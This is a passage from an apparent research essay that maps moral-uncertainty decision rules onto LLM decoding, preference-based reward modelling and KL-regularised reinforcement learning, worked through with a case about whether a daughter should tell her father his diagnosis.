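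The choice of metric also settles, without argument, how to make intertheoretic comparisons, which philosophers dispute, because it scores the candidates against every sampled answer on the same scale. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1. An answer with 1% of the probability can then change a candidate's average by at most 0.01, so MBR with bounded utilities can't be fanatical, but it also can't account for the possibility that a rare view might have far more at stake. Sakai and colleagues describe a variant that divides each sampled answer's scores by their total, which gives every sampled answer the same total influence. Variance normalisation does something similar for moral theories, and Baker's objection that it erases real differences in stakes would apply here too.

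Ichihara and colleagues also prove a limit on how far MBR can fall short of the best possible choice. One part of the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. More samples don't reduce two other parts, which depend on the distance between the model's probabilities and the distribution of human answers, and on errors in the utility function. Like a person using MEC, an assistant that used MBR to weigh moral views would need a source for the probabilities and a way to compare the stakes. The proof also takes human answers as the standard, so even a perfect result would reflect what people write and not how credible their views are.

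The comparison between averaging and MEC also fails because MEC often commits to one option, as it did to full disclosure when the daughter couldn't ask her father first. MBR with a narrow radial basis function often commits too, so we can't tell from a one-sided answer alone which rule produced it. The label "mode-seeking" is also unreliable in training. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the usual intuition that reverse KL is mode-seeking need not hold in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

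### Matching objectives to rules

| Method | What it produces | Closest rule for moral uncertainty | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss on whole texts (MAP) | The most probable text | My Favourite Theory, with each wording as a separate theory | A text's probability depends on its wording as well as its view |
| Zero-one loss on final answers (majority vote) | The most common recommendation | My Favourite Option | Votes show how often the model gives an answer, not how credible it is |
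| Expected utility (MBR) | The output with the highest average utility | MEC | Utility usually measures similarity |
| Squared loss | The average answer | Dividing a budget by credence | Most answers can't be divided like money |
| Log loss, then sampling | Each answer about as often as it appears in the data | A lottery weighted by credence | The views can't bargain first |

Jane's charitable donations show why squared loss resembles proportional rules. Suppose 60% of advisers tell her to give everything to deworming and 40% tell her to give everything to soup kitchens. A 60/40 split minimizes squared error, and Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend the same split for someone with those credences. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), by contrast, put the whole budget into deworming. Averaging can be disastrous in decisions that aren't about dividing a budget, as in the mineshaft case,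 where splitting the bricks between two shafts let all the animals die.

Sampling from a model trained with log loss reproduces the split between views across many users. Aboulalaâ argues that if a continuation is correct in 45% of similar contexts, a model should write it 45% of the time, because writing it every time would over-represent it. That makes sense for a model of how people write, but not for advice to one person. In the daughter's case, choosing answers in proportion to credence averaged 5.2, compared with 6 for always recommending disclosure. Randomizing averages the expected utilities of the possible answers, so it can never do better than the best single answer. Eikema and Aziz likewise treat sampling as a way to explore a model's distribution, not as a decision rule.

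Proportional rules aim instead to give each theory its share of influence. Sampling achieves even this only in part, because a language model that samples one answer per user has no step for trades between the views. Kaczmarek and colleagues' theory allows such trades before the lottery is drawn, and in the daughter's case the resulting compromise would be to ask first.

Common decoding settings also distort the proportions. Temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the first token of an answer determines which view it takes, a temperature of 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into about 69/31. According to Aboulalaâ, deployed chat systems also use top-p sampling by default, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95, if one view's first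 token had a probability of 96% and the other's had 4%, the second view would never appear.

### Wordings, meanings and theories

Beyond their similar formulas, the two fields share a problem. A view can lose its lead when each of its wordings is counted separately, just as a moral theory can when each of its versions is counted separately. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in multiple-choice tests. If "computer" is the listed answer, a model may give some of that answer's probability to "PC", and a wrong answer with fewer synonyms can score higher.

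*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition by adding up the probability of unlisted wordings of the answers. Suppose the exact words "tell him everything" have a probability of 0.25 and other wordings of that answer have 0.35, while the exact words "say nothing" have 0.35 and other wordings have 0.05. "Say nothing" leads by 0.10, although disclosure has 0.60 in total. The competition can't affect the result if the total probability of unlisted wordings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. Here that total is 0.40, four times the gap, so the competition can affect the result.

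A similar test works for My Favourite Theory. If someone's favourite theory leads the runner-up by more than her total credence in all the other theories, then merging those theories with the runner-up can't displace it. Tracy's favourite fails this test badly, because it leads each version of prioritarianism by only one percentage point, and the other 97 versions together have 97% of her credence.

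The obvious solution is to compare meanings instead of wordings. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines the probability of a meaning as the total probability of all the texts that express it. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers and grouping those that mean the same thing, but they need a rule for grouping. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) starts a cluster with the first answer and adds every answer that is similar enough to it. It then starts another cluster with the first remaining answer, and repeats this until no answers remain. The clusters can therefore depend on the similarity threshold and on the order in which the model wrote its answers.

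*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that splitting one answer across several clusters makes a model look less confident than it is, and merging different answers makes it look more confident. It cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Moral advice is probably harder to group, since an answer like "Tell him everything, but over several visits and only as he asks" could count as full disclosure or as asking first.

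Gustafsson and Torpman's test for when two theories count as one could be used to group moral advice. It would separate an assistant's answer that appeals to the father's choices from one that appeals to deceit, because the two reasons could lead to different answers to a follow-up question about a patient with no choices left. Someone who only needs to know what to do today would group them together. Neither grouping is wrong, but the choice between them can change which view is the favourite.

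Eikema and colleagues' clustering method resembles the rule that Gustafsson takes from Tarsney, but it uses clusters of similar answers instead of groups of comparable theories. Both weigh alternatives inside the leading group and ignore everything outside it, so the result still depends on where the group boundaries are drawn.

Expected utility doesn't depend on how moral views are divided. If the daughter splits her honesty view into two views with credences of 0.3 each and the same values, the average for telling her father everything is unchanged, because 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 equals 0.6 × 10. Likewise, MBR gives the same result whether 600 recommendations share one wording or have 600, provided that its utility function treats those wordings alike. This is an advantage of weighing views over picking a favourite, although the utility function must still specify which differences between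 answers matter.

### Committing afresh in each conversation

Gustafsson's main argument against My Favourite Theory concerns an agent who expects her credences to change before she chooses. An assistant's parameters usually stay fixed between conversations, but its probabilities depend on the prompt. One daughter may include an argument for honesty in her question, while another may include an argument for sparing her father. If the assistant commits to whichever view the prompt makes most probable, it is much like Gustafsson's agent after she reads the new paper.

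Suppose the assistant starts out evenly split between the views, and each conversation contains an argument that favours the correct view with probability q. Committing to the favoured view is worth 10 if that view is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the expected value is 10q whichever view is correct. Advising the daughter to ask first is always worth 8, so committing this way is worse on both views whenever q is below 0.8. For example, if q is 0.7 and the honesty view is correct, the assistant will advise about 700 of 1,000 daughters to tell their fathers everything and about 300 to say nothing, for an average value of 7.

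q could easily be that low. Users often present the side they already favour, and if their arguments are unrelated to which view is correct, q is 0.5 and committing is worth only 5.

The plan-dominance argument applies only to an assistant whose commitments shift with the conversation. An assistant that commits to honesty in every conversation scores 10 if the honesty view is correct, while one that always asks first scores 8, so asking first isn't better on both views. The familiar objection to always committing to honesty is that it ignores the stakes on the welfare view.

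It is less clear whose plan the argument counts against. Gustafsson's principle covers plans that an agent can intentionally follow, and an assistant with no memory of other conversations can't coordinate with them. It also can't apply Gustafsson and Torpman's rule for ties, which, as MacAskill and colleagues explain, depends on which theory the agent violated last. The assistant could therefore endorse both John's sabotage on Wednesday and his self-punishment on Thursday.

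Developers, however, choose a policy for all conversations at once. They could train the assistant to recommend asking first no matter what arguments a user offers, which would be a form of resolute choice. Gustafsson objected that resolute choice gives one moment a special status for no good reason. Developers have a practical reason to give training that status, since that is when they set the policy. His other objection still applies, because the assistant would ignore good moral arguments along with bad ones.

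MEC handles both kinds of argument, provided that the exchange rate between the views stays fixed and the assistant judges correctly how much each argument should change its credences. If the assistant starts with equal credence in the two views, an argument that favours the correct view with probability q should raise its credence in the favoured view to q. The option that view recommends, either telling the father everything or saying nothing, then has an expected choiceworthiness of 10q, compared with 8 for asking first. MEC therefore recommends asking first until q passes 0.8, the point where committing to the favoured view starts to do better.

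## How preference training combines raters who disagree

To maximise expected choiceworthiness, an assistant would need to know how good each answer is on each moral view. But developers who train on human preferences usually record only which of two answers a rater prefers. If the raters hold different moral views, the loss function that turns their choices into rewards also determines how those views are combined.

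### From choices to rewards

The standard reward model goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer a over answer b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training looks for the rewards with the lowest log loss on the recorded choices. If a share p of raters prefers a to b, the average loss on that pair is

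−p log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

With a single pair of answers, the best rewards reproduce the raters' split exactly. A 60/40 split gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With more answers, an exact fit may be impossible because each answer has only one reward for all its comparisons.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what the model learns when raters' choices depend on information it isn't given, which they call hidden context. This could be the rater's moral view, the instructions they received or the day of the week. They proved that the best-fitting rewards rank answers by Borda score, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to one of the others. Ranking by this score is equivalent to a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

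Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest loss, a tiny change to any one reward makes no difference, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) is zero:

Σ [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(b)] = 0

The sum runs over the other answers b, and P(b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. Under the model, the expected number of wins for a therefore equals its average number of wins among the raters, which is its Borda score before dividing by the number of opponents. An answer with a higher reward always has more expected wins, if we count a comparison with itself as half a win. So ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking players in tournaments.

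The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an even mix of pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any reward. If some answers appear more often than others, the Borda score becomes the chance of beating an opponent drawn from that uneven mix. That last assumption matters more, because real reward models compute all their rewards from shared parameters and can't adjust one answer's reward in isolation. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, which a true Borda ranking never does.

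### How a bad answer can decide the winner

Suppose 60% of raters hold the honesty view and 40% the welfare view, and each rater always picks the answer that scores higher on her view. The table shows how often each of the daughter's options beats each other option.

| Answer | Against "tell everything" | Against "ask first" | Against "say nothing" | Against the half-truth | Total (Borda score) |
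|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him everything | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Ask him first | 40% | – | 60% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Say nothing | 40% | 40% | – | 40% | 1.2 |
| Tell him a half-truth | 40% | 0% | 60% | – | 1.0 |

The best-fitting rewards are about 0.54 for asking first, 0.32 for telling everything, −0.32 for silence and −0.54 for the half-truth. With these rewards, the model predicts that 55% of raters prefer asking first to telling everything, although only 40% do. Asking first still gets the highest reward because every rater prefers it to the half-truth.

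If the developers never show raters the half-truth, the scores become 1.2 for telling everything, 1.0 for asking first and 0.8 for silence. The assistant then learns to recommend telling everything, although no rater has changed her mind and none liked the half-truth best. Asking first has the higher expected choiceworthiness in both cases, by 8 to 6.

Adding more bad answers helps the compromise further. If raters see nine different half-truths, asking first wins by 10 to 9.9 even when 90% of them hold the honesty view. This could easily happen by accident, because the candidate answers usually come from a language model, which may write many versions of the same thing. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each answer less weight the more it resembles the others. Nine near-identical half-truths would then count about as much as one, and telling everything would win. Developers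 would still need a way to measure similarity, and they would still have to decide whether to include a half-truth at all.

Raters can also get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If the honesty raters pretended to prefer the half-truth to asking first, telling everything would win with 1.8, ahead of the half-truth at 1.6 and asking first at 1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to do this.

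### What choices leave out

Borda scores depend on how each rater ranks the answers, whereas expected utility depends on how much each rater values them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that we can calculate a Borda score by converting each rater's values into percentiles among the available answers and then averaging the percentiles. If silence were worth 30 instead of 10 on the welfare view, it would still be that view's top answer, so its Borda score would stay at 1.2, but the answer with the highest expected choiceworthiness would change to silence.

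A chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions illustrates the harm of ignoring how strongly raters care. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for most users and badly hurts the few who need it. But ignoring the strength of preferences also prevents fanaticism, where a small group with extreme preferences takes over the reward model, because multiplying one view's values by a million changes no Borda score.

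The answer with the highest Borda score can differ from the one with the highest expected utility, even when a majority of raters prefers the higher-utility answer in every pair. In one of the paper's examples, 60% of raters value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The averages are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and a majority prefers the answer with the higher average in each pair. Yet b has the highest Borda score, 1.3 against 1.2 for a, because 90% of raters prefer b to c, while only 60% prefer a to c.

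A different loss wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. The second answer is better on average. If it were worth 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average, but the raters would make the same choices. The ranking learned from their choices matches the ranking by average value if the differences between raters act like random noise that is equally large for every answer. Moral disagreement rarely meets that condition, since it affects some answers far more than others.

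Developers could instead ask raters for numerical scores and fit them with squared loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model would then learn the average score. This would bring training closer to maximising expected choiceworthiness, but only if a 10 from an honesty rater meant as much as a 10 from a welfare rater. Developers would therefore still face the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

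Their experiment on real data used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness judgments and 25.1% for one trained on both. This result is consistent with the Borda theorem but is weak evidence for it, because other ways of combining the two standards could also give a figure in between.

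### The Borda rule for moral theories

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for a person whose moral theories only rank her options. An option's score under each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. She weights each score by her credence in that theory and adds the results. If no theory ranks two options equally, this gives the same overall ranking as counting only the lower-ranked options, as in the table above.

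In one example, Julia is a judge who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. She has 34% credence in a theory that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she would convict. Under the Borda rule, she would order a retrial, which scores 1.34 points against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction, because every theory ranks it first or second.

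The rule doesn't automatically favour compromises. If two equally credible theories rank three options in opposite orders, all three tie. If one theory is more credible, its top choice wins. So if the half-truth isn't an option, asking first can't be the sole winner, however credence is split between honesty and welfare. MacAskill and colleagues accept such ties because they think an agent should be neutral about moral risk.

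They also admit that removing a losing option can change the winner. They tentatively accept this, partly because the usual worry about it in elections is tactical voting, which can't happen when the rankings come from moral theories. Raters can misreport their rankings, so this defence doesn't apply to preference training.

Splitting an option into several similar ones can also change the winner. In another of their cases, a runaway train is heading for five people, and Sophie can flick a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. The Borda rule ranks flicking the switch first. But if she can flick it either left or right, doing nothing comes first. They solve this by giving every option a size and dividing that size when the option splits. The similarity weights for reward models work in much the same way, and both methods require someone to decide how large each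 region of possible answers is.

The Borda rule is also open to Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory.

### Letting majorities decide

Developers often have several raters judge the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these labels replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the daughter's case, telling everything beats each of the three alternatives by 60% to 40%, so it comes first with or without the half-truth. Discarding the minority's choices is therefore enough to make training favor one moral view instead of a compromise.

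A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a pairwise majority vote. Both the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices, select the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the daughter's case, both rules reproduce the honesty view's entire ranking, so the welfare raters have no influence. When there are only two views and each ranks every answer, following the majority is equivalent to My Favourite Theory with rater shares in place of credences.

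An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed losses for training reward models towards these rules. If Δ is the reward of the answer that the rater chose minus the reward of the other, their Kemeny loss is

σ(−Δ / τ)

As τ shrinks towards zero, the loss approaches 1 whenever the model contradicts the rater and 0 whenever it agrees. Unlike log loss, which keeps growing as a contradiction gets larger, this loss levels off. Its optimum provably approaches the best Kemeny ranking that the reward model can represent as τ shrinks.

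The Copeland loss gives each comparison a score that levels off at 1 if the rewards agree with it and at −1 if they contradict it, and adds a small penalty for large reward gaps. The proof for this loss is weaker, and shows only that the best reward gap for a single pair has the same sign as the majority's preference. But if the scores level off completely and the penalty is negligible, maximising the total score is the same as minimising the number of contradictions. The loss then has the same optimum as the Kemeny loss, and that optimum can differ from a Copeland ranking when majorities conflict.

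An and colleagues tested both losses only on synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate reward for each option. The Copeland loss found the Copeland winner when majorities were stable but was unreliable near ties. The Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did. An and colleagues didn't train a language model or study the effects of optimising these rewards.

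MacAskill and colleagues reject all rules that always pick a Condorcet winner, because raising one's credence in a theory can make such a rule switch to an option that the theory ranks lower. In their example, a military commander's credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The Simpson–Kramer method, a Condorcet rule, then switches from option D to option B, although that theory ranks D higher. If the same thing happened in training, recruiting more raters with a particular view could move the assistant away from what those raters want, which can't happen under the Borda rule.

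### Cycles and Nash learning

Majority votes don't always produce a ranking. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager who must hire one of three applicants. He has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. If these were shares of raters, 70% would prefer A to B, 60% B to C, and 70% C to A. Under the Borda rule, which scores each applicant by the average number of others ranked below them, C wins with 1.1 points, against 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B.

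No set of rewards can match a cycle like this. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that the reward gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, but matching all three majorities would require every gap to be positive. They also prove that the problem can grow as a reward model learns to tell more answers apart, because finer distinctions can reveal more cycles. In their experiments on synthetic and real preferences, models that drew an intermediate number of distinctions often had the lowest error.

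Nash learning from human feedback uses raters' preferences directly instead of rewards. Two copies of the assistant each write an answer, and a preference model estimates which one the raters would prefer. The goal of training is a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, a 2026 paper on voting principles in alignment, notes that this solution coincides with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed in 1984.

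In Jason's case, the maximal lottery picks A 20% of the time and B and C 40% each. These probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities, not on first-choice support, which is 30% for both A and B. Any other mixture would lose to some rival. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, Nash learning would therefore always recommend telling the father everything. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) cites the inventors of Nash learning as arguing that it can produce more varied answers than reward-based training. That can hold when majorities form a cycle, but a 60/40 split between two views isn't enough.

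Nash learning has a better worst case. Halpern and colleagues compare the average value to raters that a method achieves with the best possible average, when each rater supplies one comparison. Let η measure how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. For large η, the best possible average is at most about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves, and no method can guarantee a smaller factor. For Bradley-Terry rewards without a penalty, the worst-case factor is at least about η and may grow as fast as η². Nash learning can still do worse on a particular question. For the daughter's question, it picks an answer worth 6 on average, while Bradley-Terry picks one worth 8 if raters have seen the half-truth.

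### Giving each view its share

When raters are split almost evenly between two answers, reward-based training and Nash learning both commit to the slightly more popular one. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose giving each answer a probability close to the share of raters who like it best, which they call population-proportional alignment.

The method starts from an upper limit, u, on the share of raters whose first choice is a given answer. If 40% of raters prefer silence to telling everything, then silence can't be the first choice of more than 40%. An answer's u is therefore the lowest share of raters who prefer it in any head-to-head comparison with another answer. In the daughter's case, u is 0.6 for telling everything, 0.4 for asking first, 0.4 for silence and 0 for the half-truth. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to its u. The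 limits add up to 1.4, so the assistant would recommend telling everything in 3/7 of runs, asking first in 2/7 and silence in 2/7.

The true shares of first choices are 60% for telling everything, 40% for silence and none for asking first. The method can't recover them because a different population would make exactly the same choices:

| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Everything, nothing, ask first, half-truth |
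| 20% | Everything, ask first, half-truth, nothing |
| 40% | Ask first, half-truth, nothing, everything |

In this example, 40% of raters rank "asking first" highest and nobody ranks "silence" highest, yet every percentage in the earlier table of contests stays the same. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pairwise choices can always match each group's true share. Their method guarantees every group at least a certain fraction of its share, which in this example is 1/1.4, or about 71%. An adjustable setting moves the method towards choosing a single winner, and at the extreme the method becomes the Simpson–Kramer method.

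One test of the method used rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. The first score was how often people would prefer the recommended film to a random one. The second was how well the worst-served group did, from 0 (its favourite never appears) to 1 (its favourite appears at least as often as its share). Reward-based training scored 77.8% and 0, Nash learning 77.1% and 0, and the most proportional version of the new method 59.9% and 0.49. On questions about favourite colours, a small language model trained with this version scored 61.6% and 0.09, against 85.7% and 0 with direct preference optimisation. The differences were smaller on more realistic prompts, where another language model had to judge which group each answer suited, so there is still little evidence that the method works for language models.

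The next table compares the methods on the daughter's question, assuming training fully optimises each objective with no penalty for diverging from the reference model.

| Method | With the half-truth | Without it | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (Borda) | Ask first | Tell everything | Compromises or commits, depending on the answers shown |
| Copeland or Kemeny | Tell everything | Tell everything | Commits |
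| Nash learning | Tell everything | Tell everything | Commits here, but spreads over a cycle |
| Population-proportional | Everything 3/7, ask 2/7, nothing 2/7 | The same | Spreads |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Ask first | Ask first | Weighs |

### Rater shares and credences

All of these voting rules would work equally well with credences in place of rater shares, but rater shares depend on whom the developers recruit. In the Indian hospital survey, patients favoured full disclosure far more often than caregivers did, so a panel of patients could train a very different assistant from a panel of caregivers. Neither panel would have given a reason to think its view is more likely to be correct.

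The recorded choices may not even reveal what share of raters holds each moral view. The data would look the same whether 60% of raters were firmly committed to honesty over welfare or every rater was torn between the two and followed the honesty view 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. They report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the different types of rater, under certain assumptions about how preferences relate to the features of an answer. The time a rater takes to choose may also show how strongly she feels.

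Developers who chose their credences by moral argument could still use these methods. If they gave the honesty view a credence of 0.6 but only 30% of their raters held it, they could count each honesty rater's choices 3.5 times as heavily as each welfare rater's. They would need to know which view each rater held, but standard preference datasets rarely record that.

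## How reward maximisation narrows or keeps the range of answers

Giving some raters' choices more weight changes the reward for each answer, but an assistant's behaviour also depends on how reinforcement learning uses those rewards. The same four rewards can produce an assistant that gives every daughter the same advice, or one that gives four kinds of advice almost equally often. The difference comes mostly from β, which sets how strongly training penalises the assistant for diverging from the reference model.

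### The target behind the training

Let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model and π(y) its probability under the model in training. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

GX-Chen and colleagues give a short proof of what the best solution looks like. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

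J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β]

Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every model. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum. Training therefore minimises the reverse KL divergence to π*, and a flexible model can match π* even if π* has several peaks. If a perfectly trained model gives only one answer, it does so because π* puts almost all its probability on that answer.

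Dividing the optimum for one answer by the optimum for another removes Z:

log [π*(a) / π*(b)] = log [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

Only the differences between rewards matter here, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so we can learn little from a value of β without knowing the scale of the rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the optimum makes that answer exp(0.1/0.001) = exp(100) times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 2.6 × 10⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That is strictly true, but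 no user will ever see an answer with odds of 10⁴³ to 1 against it.

If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model for any β. To test this case, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small language model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already produced more often. The optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2, so chance during training probably narrows the range too.

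### The daughter's options at different values of β

The formula also applies to the daughter's question if the reward is each option's expected choiceworthiness and the reference model gives all four options the same probability. This is only an illustration, because GX-Chen and colleagues didn't study moral advice. At β = 1, the four terms are exp(8) = 2,981, exp(6) = 403, exp(4) = 55 and exp(3) = 20. They add up to 3,459, so the probability of asking first is 2,981/3,459, or about 86%.

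| Recommendation | Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask him first | 8 | almost 100% | 86% | 32% |
| Tell him everything | 6 | almost 0% | 12% | 26% |
| Say nothing | 4 | almost 0% | 2% | 22% |
| Tell him a half-truth | 3 | almost 0% | 1% | 20% |

At β = 10, the assistant gives all four recommendations often because a strong penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, and here the reference model doesn't favour good advice over bad. The variety has little to do with giving weight to the minority view. The assistant recommends silence, the best option under a view with a credence of 0.4, 22% of the time, but it also recommends the half-truth, which isn't the best option under any view, 20% of the time. The average value of its advice is 5.6, below the 6 it would achieve by always recommending full disclosure.

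Narrowing isn't always a loss. If the reward is expected choiceworthiness, an assistant that gives only the highest-scoring answer does what MEC (maximising expected choiceworthiness) recommends.

Real reference models are rarely uniform. Suppose that before this stage the model recommends full disclosure in 60% of its answers, silence in 36%, and asking first and the half-truth in 2% each. At β = 1, full disclosure now gets 75% and asking first only 19%, although asking first has the higher reward. Two answers become equally likely when

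r(a) − r(b) = β × [log π_ref(b) − log π_ref(a)]

so asking first overtakes full disclosure only when β falls below 2 / log 30, or about 0.59. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition in a simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13, and the trained model did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

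Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by using the forward KL in the penalty, because of its reputation for covering everything in a distribution. The optimum then has a different form,

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the uniform reference model, asking first gets 79% at β = 1 and 33% at β = 10, against 86% and 32% under the usual penalty. The forward version leaves more probability on poor answers when β is small, but it still concentrates on the best one, which gets about 98% at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the range of answers depends mainly on β, the reward gaps and the reference model, and much less on the direction of the KL divergence.

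### Rewards from a divided panel

Collapse is more worrying when the reward reflects a narrow majority among raters. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two answers that 51% and 49% of raters prefer. A perfect Bradley-Terry reward model gives them a reward gap of log(51/49), or about 0.04. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, training would raise the probability of the majority's answer to 100%. With a penalty of weight β and an evenly split reference model, the optimal probability of that answer is 51% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. If raters split 60/40 instead, it reaches 98% at β = 0.1.

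Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They stress that a perfect reward model doesn't prevent it, because it comes from how training uses the reward. Even with β = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model is neutral. If the reference model favours the first answer by 90% to 10%, the trained model will give it about 90% of the time, although the raters are almost evenly divided.

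Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's answers are. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which matches the 51/49 split exactly. The weight is essential because, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, an entropy bonus with a small coefficient exaggerates reward gaps just as a small β does.

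Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained language model and the preferences in the reward model. Their method reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both models were still some way from matching the reward model's preferences.

However, this method can match the reward model without matching the raters. With the best-fitting rewards for the panel of 60% honesty raters and 40% welfare raters, the assistant would recommend asking first to 39% of daughters, telling everything to 31%, silence to 16% and the half-truth to 13%, although no rater ranked the half-truth first. The method would match the raters only if they disagreed purely because of noise.

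### Levelling the good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that every good answer becomes equally likely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers that reach it, MARA picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every good answer with

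r(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

and leaves the other rewards alone. In the formula for the optimum, π_ref(y) then cancels out, so all good answers get the same probability as the anchor. The less likely an answer was under the reference model, the larger its bonus.

When they repeated the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced the two almost equally often and still followed the required format. They also trained a small chat model on open-ended requests and scored its answers with a reward model not used in training. MARA scored 1.45 with the usual penalty and 1.60 with the forward version, against 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 and 4.6. But a measure of how far the answers differed in meaning didn't improve, and it was higher before any reinforcement learning. In a third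 test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules, but they weren't more varied in overall structure.

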